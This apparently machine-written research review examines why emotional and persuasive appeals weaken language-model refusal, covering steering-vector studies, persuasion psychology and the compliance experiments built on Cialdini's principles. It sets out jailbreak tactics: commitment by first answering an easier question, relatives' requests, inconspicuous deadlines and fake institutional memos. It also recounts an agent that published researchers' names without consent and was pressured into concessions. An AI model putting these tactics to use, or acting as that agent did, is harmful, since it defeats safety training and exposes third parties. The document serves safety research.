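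Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered as the persona would, then answered a new one. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of the crossover point correlated with the actual crossover point at 0.97.

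The formula fits the behaviour impressively well, but two separate mechanisms would also follow it if each added a fixed amount to the score for the persona's answer. The formula also covers only concepts with two values and one way of building vectors. It breaks down at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. N is the number of worked examples in the prompt, so it has no obvious value for a single emotional plea.

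In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that two prompts with the same content produced beliefs of different strength, which is a reason to doubt that one number can describe a belief. They gave nine models evidence about a biased coin, then added new tosses to see how firmly each model held its estimate. An ideal reasoner would give a list of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses the same weight, 64 observations. Across the models, the list carried the weight of 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151.

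A steering vector could produce the same estimate as a list of tosses. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect persisted in a model with a different attention design. Li and colleagues suggest that models recover the strength of a belief by attending again to the text behind it, and a vector adds no text. By analogy, a model could attend to a plea throughout a conversation, whereas the effect of a briefly applied vector might not survive the user's next message. Most refusal experiments would miss this difference because they keep adding the vector.

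### Can any prompt reach a steered state?

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that prompting and steering are not equivalent inside the model, and they explicitly dispute the shared-belief account. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and these produce a finite set of points in a continuous activation space. They prove that adding a steering vector to one of these points has probability zero of landing exactly on another, even if it is a difference-of-means vector, which comes from the model itself. A vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

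They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using vectors for refusal and for an evil persona. Trying every token in the vocabulary recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With enough examples the model stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered state, which suggests that the examples and the steering vector produce the same behaviour in different ways. But the distance covers every dimension, and a long prefix changes many that are unrelated to refusal.

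The theorem is correct, but its standard of an exact match between activations is too strict. It rules out a match even when the steering vector is too small to change a single word of the output. It also builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so by the same standard two paraphrases of one plea would put the model in different states. A more relevant test for jailbreaks is whether a prompt can come close to the steered state in the dimensions that affect refusal, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. The theorem also doesn't rule out the shared-belief account, since two states can differ in many ways and still represent the same belief.

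Steering that pushes activations far from any natural state is a more serious problem than steering that fails to match one exactly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model's predictions of numbers drawn from a bell curve. As the average of those numbers changed, the activations followed a curved path. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 took the activations off that path, and when the prediction was centred on 500, it was much too spread out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how such edits can activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary input. An emotion vector could weaken refusal through a pathway that no emotional appeal would activate. Researchers can reduce that risk by measuring how far real emotional prompts move the activations and keeping steered activations within that range.

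## Which appeals persuasion psychology predicts models will resist

Besides measuring activations, researchers can study how emotional appeals work by looking at which ones succeed. If appeals weaken refusal by raising something like arousal, the most agitating ones should work best. Research on people suggests a different pattern, because people often resist an emotional appeal once they notice its purpose. Language models could have learned either response, since the human writing they learn from has many examples of people both falling for flattery and seeing through it.

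### Theories of persuasion and resistance

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and co-author of both studies by Meincke and colleagues, groups persuasive techniques under seven principles:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to something try to act consistently with it, so a small request makes a larger one easier.
- Liking: people help those they like, and praise and similarity encourage liking.
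- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return favours.
- Scarcity: people value things more when supply or time is running out.
- Social proof: people do what comparable others do.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as relatives.

Flattery falls under the principle of liking, and urgency under scarcity. Guilt and sympathy have no principle of their own, so experiments built on this list don't test them.

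Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. A shopper who recognises a compliment as a sales technique, for example, can discount it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in the course notes *34.5 Persuasion and attitude change*, found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how accessible those motives are and how much mental capacity people have available. This suggests that language models will resist obvious tactics more often than subtle ones, and that they will resist better if they reason before answering.

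Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. It comes from pressure rather than from spotting a tactic, so a sincere ultimatum should provoke more of it than a clumsy compliment. If models react similarly, threats, scolding and insistent demands should do badly. Threatening and scolding wording was among the least successful in Panda and Rai's comparison of emotional styles. But hostile wording also makes the user look dangerous, and a model could refuse for that reason alone.

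O'Keefe explains the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (2003). People who think little about a message rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's apparent expertise, while the response of people who think hard about it depends on its arguments. A language model that reasons at length should therefore be swayed less by praise or a famous name, and more by a good reason such as a real emergency.

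O'Keefe points out that researchers using this theory can't say in advance what makes an argument strong, because they define a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people consider it carefully. So the theory doesn't predict whether a model will accept a deadline or a misfortune as a good reason to help.

### Seven principles and three reasoning models

The 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues covered 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, using the insult request and a request for restricted chemical information. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In 2026 they moved to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, and used six requests for restricted chemical information. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations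 for every combination:

3 models × 6 requests × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

The overall rise from 35.3% to 51.3% conceals large differences between the principles.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult request | Three reasoning models | Lift in reasoning models | Odds ratio in reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% | 36 points | 5.5 |
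| Unity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% | 22 points | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% | 19 points | 2.4 |
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% | 10 points | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% | 7 points | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% | 7 points | 1.4 |

The odds ratios make it easier to compare principles with different control rates, and ranking the principles by odds ratio leaves their order almost unchanged. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

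"Compliance" here includes partial answers that withheld key details, so the figures aren't standard attack success rates. Meincke and colleagues also used a pilot to choose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Persuasion can change compliance most on such requests. If the overall odds ratio of 1.93 applied to a request that a model answers 1% of the time, persuasion would raise compliance only to 1.9%.

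Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. The 18,000 conversations used one pair of prompts per principle, so they measure that pair's effect precisely but provide little evidence about other wordings. Scarcity had the second-largest effect of the seven in GPT-4o mini but only the fifth-largest in the newer models, for which Meincke and colleagues also changed the request and the way they presented the deadline.

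Compliance with the control prompts also varied, from 19% to 57%, even though they contained the same six requests and went to the same three models. That 38-point spread is larger than the increase from any persuasion principle. In GPT-4o mini, the control for social proof said that only 8% of other models had complied, which should have discouraged compliance. But it also presented the request as part of a study and said the user didn't mind, and the model complied 90% of the time, compared with 19% for the plain request. The setting of a request can evidently matter more than the persuasive technique, perhaps because it changes how harmful the request looks.

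Authority and unity allow a fairer comparison because their published examples use similar imagined scenes. In both controls a stranger makes the request, and compliance is nearly equal, at 25% and 23%. Compliance rose 10 points when a famous scientist replaced the stranger and 22 points when a relative did. Knowledge at Wharton reports that compliance rose from 6% to 66% in one such test on Claude Haiku 4.5.

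### When a model notices the tactic

The reasoning models sometimes named the persuasion attempt before they answered. One responded to praise by writing, "The user is trying to butter me up". Persuasion knowledge predicts this, and praise was also one of the two weakest techniques in the study.

Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro go further in a PsyPost interview, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*. They said that models that detect a tactic "rebel against it" and that compliance then drops sharply. Newer models sometimes replied that time pressure would not work on them. For time pressure to work, the researchers had to mention the deadline among routine details so that it didn't look artificial.

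These remarks are the best evidence that models resist tactics they recognise, but they come without figures. It would help to compare how often models complied when they named the tactic and when they didn't. That comparison wouldn't show that recognising the tactic caused the refusal, because a model may be more likely to mention flattery when it has already judged the request to be harmful. To test the cause, researchers would need to vary how obvious the praise is while keeping its content similar.

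A small average effect could also hide two large ones. Suppose that praise raises compliance by 15 points when a model fails to notice it and lowers compliance by 15 points when it does. If the model notices in 27% of conversations, the average lift is

0.73 × 15 − 0.27 × 15 = 6.9 points

which is about what the study found. If the model noticed half the time, the average would be zero, and praise would appear to do nothing.

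We can't tell from the 2026 study whether reasoning explains the smaller effects in the newer models, because reasoning was on in every conversation and GPT-4o mini differs from the newer models in many other ways. Meincke and colleagues instead conclude from the same results that susceptibility to persuasion lies beneath explicit reasoning, because it persists when a model deliberates. Running the same models with reasoning on and off would test both ideas.

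Some persuasion also depends on details that a simple emotional account wouldn't predict. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something when told that people in a survey said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. If the appeal worked by creating a general state of social pressure, both surveys should have had an effect. The models seem to treat human opinion as relevant evidence.

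### Guilt, with and without a real mistake

O'Keefe's review, *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), describes guilt as potentially a very powerful means of influence. But in the five studies it covers that compared guilt appeals of differing explicitness, the more explicit ones persuaded people less. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) give the correlation as −0.26 in *When guilt works*.

Blunt appeals fail even though they do make people feel something. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a meta-analysis of 26 results, found that stronger appeals made people feel guiltier (r = 0.29) and angrier (r = 0.24), but the amount of guilt an appeal produced was unrelated to its effect on attitudes and intentions. That comparison is between studies rather than individuals, so guilt could still affect some people's decisions. But the finding is a reason not to assume that an emotional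 appeal works through the emotion it is named after.

O'Keefe complained in 2003 that researchers rarely checked whether the people who felt guiltier were the ones a message persuaded. A typical study measured both guilt and persuasion but didn't report how they were related, because researchers treated the guilt measurement as a check that their message worked as intended. Research on emotional jailbreaks has a similar gap without a reversal test.

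Peng and colleagues combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found that guilt appeals had a small average effect (Hedges' g = 0.19). People who saw a guilt appeal scored, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those who saw a neutral message. This average covers seven kinds of outcome, including feeling guilty, so it doesn't measure persuasion alone.

Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* reports that guilt appeals were not effective when they made people feel responsible for a misdeed, and worked better when the problem seemed fixable and the message proposed something to do. The persuasion researcher Robin Nabi similarly explains in Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* that saying "we" need to change, instead of "you", means the listener is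 no longer the bad guy.

A guilt appeal in a jailbreak usually blames the model in advance for what will happen if it refuses. The appeal proposes an action, but it is explicit and accusatory, and the user's purpose is obvious. If models respond as people do, most of these appeals should fail.

In experiments, people were more likely to comply with a request after they had actually done something wrong. O'Keefe's review reports a correlation of 0.28 between transgression and compliance. Peng and colleagues caution that people might comply for reasons other than guilt.

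An AI agent gave in in a similar situation in early 2026. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in six agents that ran on chat servers and had email accounts and persistent memory. One agent, Ash, ran on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of the six complained angrily and said every remedy Ash offered was inadequate. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server. It then tried to turn other users away.

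Ash's concessions had limits. It refused to delete its whole memory file, even when the researcher offered forgiveness in return. It had been repeating for over an hour that it planned to leave, but it dropped the plan immediately when its owner said it was free to stay.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the concessions to training that encourages models to respond to distress, and they think the pressure worked because the agent really had done something wrong. In another of their cases, the agents resisted an attempt at manipulation because they recognised the pattern. Both cases fit the human research well, since a complaint about a real mistake starts out genuine and so doesn't look like a tactic.

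But this is one agent in one conversation, without a control. Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* describes the agents as easily guilt-tripped, although the guilt case concerns only Ash. Removing someone's name when they object is also the right thing to do, so emotion isn't needed to explain the early concessions. Commitment may explain the later ones as much as guilt does, because each concession made the next demand a smaller step, and the researcher used every inconsistency in Ash's statements against it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that guilt might push a model into a state of artificial "depression", but they didn't measure its activations. Ash suddenly reversed course after one message from the owner, which suggests that it was following whoever seemed entitled to decide more than acting on lingering guilt.

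In a controlled version, the agent would make a mistake in half of the runs and receive the same complaint in all of them. If real wrongdoing matters, the complaint should produce more concessions after a mistake. The request that follows should be unrelated to repairing the damage. Otherwise, an attempt to fix the mistake would look like an effect of emotional pressure.

### Where arousal and recognition disagree

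Steering towards high arousal lowered refusal in Llama 3.1-8B, so an arousal-based account predicts that agitating appeals will weaken refusal. A persuasion-knowledge account predicts that an appeal's success depends on whether the model recognises it as a tactic. The table compares these predictions with compliance rates from experiments with matched controls.

| Appeal | Arousal account | Persuasion knowledge | GPT-4o mini, 2025 | Newer models, 2026 |
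|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Unclear, since guilt can be agitated or subdued | Blunt blame fails, but a complaint about a real mistake may work | No data | No controlled data; one agent made large concessions |
| Urgency | Compliance rises, most of all with a dramatic deadline | Compliance rises if the deadline looks incidental | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63%, with an inconspicuous deadline |
| Flattery | Little change or a small rise | Compliance rises only if the praise goes unnoticed | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26%; some reasoning named the flattery |
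| Sympathy | Compliance falls with grief and rises with panic | An open plea fails, but hardship mentioned in passing may work | No data | No data |

The two accounts differ most over urgency. A dramatic deadline should raise arousal more than a dull one, but it is also easier to recognise as a tactic. Meincke and Shapiro's experience favours the recognition account, since the deadline worked when they made it inconspicuous. Their published example has no emotional language and reads like routine technical data.

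However, even a plainly worded countdown could raise a model's "desperate" reading, just as a larger dose raised Claude's "afraid" reading in the Tylenol test. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could present the same deadline in dramatic or plain language, vary whether it is prominent or placed among other details, and measure arousal just before the reply. If recognition matters most, the prominent versions should succeed less often, even when their arousal readings are higher.

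The results for flattery fit persuasion knowledge fairly well, although the evidence is indirect. Flattery raised compliance by 22 points in GPT-4o mini and by 7 in the reasoning models, and the odds ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.5. Better recognition of flattery could explain the decline, but so could the change from a harmless insult to requests that safety training targets. Praising a model's explanations might also raise compliance by implying that it has answered similar questions before. The control prompt for the reasoning models controls for this possibility, because it mentions earlier discussions without praising them.

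Nobody has run a matched test of sympathy on harmful requests, but one comparison in the 2025 study is suggestive. In the control for unity, the user tells GPT-4o mini that few people understand how they feel, then asks it to insult them. The model complied 2% of the time, compared with 19% for the plain request, perhaps because the user seemed unhappy. If so, sympathy can work against a request when granting it might hurt the person asking, which fits the finding by Miao and colleagues that distress can increase over-refusal. A plea for help with something that would harm a third party might have a different effect, because sympathy for the user would then favour answering.

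### Why the strongest appeals are hardly emotional

In the reasoning models, commitment, unity and social proof produced the largest lifts, averaging 26 points. Liking and scarcity, the two principles closest to emotional appeals, averaged 8. Similarly, in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a model attacking AI agents without human guidance settled on prompts that imitate institutional authority, such as compliance policies and internal memos.

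Persuasion therefore doesn't need obvious emotional content to weaken refusal. A model that complies because it has just answered a similar question, or because it is told that other students ask about the topic, isn't responding to agitated wording. It seems simpler to suppose that these cues work through the same mechanism as deadlines and compliments. All of them may change the model's estimate of whether answering is appropriate, with emotional appeals being a weak and conspicuous way to do this.

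The size of the effects doesn't show whether the appeals work through emotion-like states, because the appeals may not be equally strong. For example, one sentence of praise is a mild use of liking, while getting a model to answer a closely related question first is a strong use of commitment. A more intense emotional appeal might work better, or it might only be easier to recognise. Emotional appeals could also work through an emotion-like state even if other appeals don't.

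Commitment also has a less closely matched control than the others. In the control, the model receives only the target request, but with persuasion it first answers an easier request. That extra exchange adds relevant technical content to the conversation, so either the content or the model's earlier compliance could explain the lift.

The reciprocity prompts help to separate these possibilities. In the published examples, the user provides instructions for the same easier request, so the prompt contains similar content that the model did not write. Compliance was 24% in the control and 31% with the reciprocity prompts, compared with 83% when the model had answered the easier request itself. The comparison isn't controlled, because the wording differs in other ways, but relevant content alone seems unlikely to explain the commitment effect, and it apparently matters that the model wrote the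 answer. This would fit the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which the earlier answer would be evidence that the model is an assistant that answers such questions.

An innocent-looking question is also hard to recognise as persuasion. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block contrast overt persuasion attempts, which people tend to filter through their persuasion knowledge, with influences on their behaviour that they often don't notice. Commitment belongs in the second group because the first request gives no sign of what will follow. Flattery is overt, and its effect was much smaller than commitment's.

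A defender of the emotional account can reply that commitment and unity also involve emotion. A request from a relative suggests affection, and a successful exchange with a user might create something like rapport. The 2025 version of unity was openly affectionate, with the user telling the model that it understood them and felt like family. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, also groups emotional, reciprocity-based and commitment-based persuasion together because all three imitate a relationship between the user and the model.

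This reply is plausible, since adding the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic. If a relative's request raised the "loving" reading, unity could weaken refusal through warmth, without the agitation that the arousal account requires. Praise is the most direct attempt to create warmth, so its weak effect counts against warmth as the general explanation. But praise is easier for a model to detect as a tactic than a family relationship is.

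The person in the scene also already knows a relative, so the request may look less suspicious whatever the model's emotional state. If so, a trusted but disliked relative should be about as persuasive as a loved one, whereas the loved one should be more persuasive if warmth is responsible.

No one has measured emotion vectors during these experiments, but researchers could with an open-weight model. Before the target request, the model would answer a related or unrelated question in a friendly or businesslike conversation. If commitment works through rapport, a friendly conversation about something unrelated should raise both the "loving" reading and compliance. A businesslike conversation about a related topic should be enough to raise compliance if commitment works because the model has already answered a similar question. Researchers could then hold the "loving" reading at its businesslike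 level during the friendly conversations to test whether warmth contributed to compliance.
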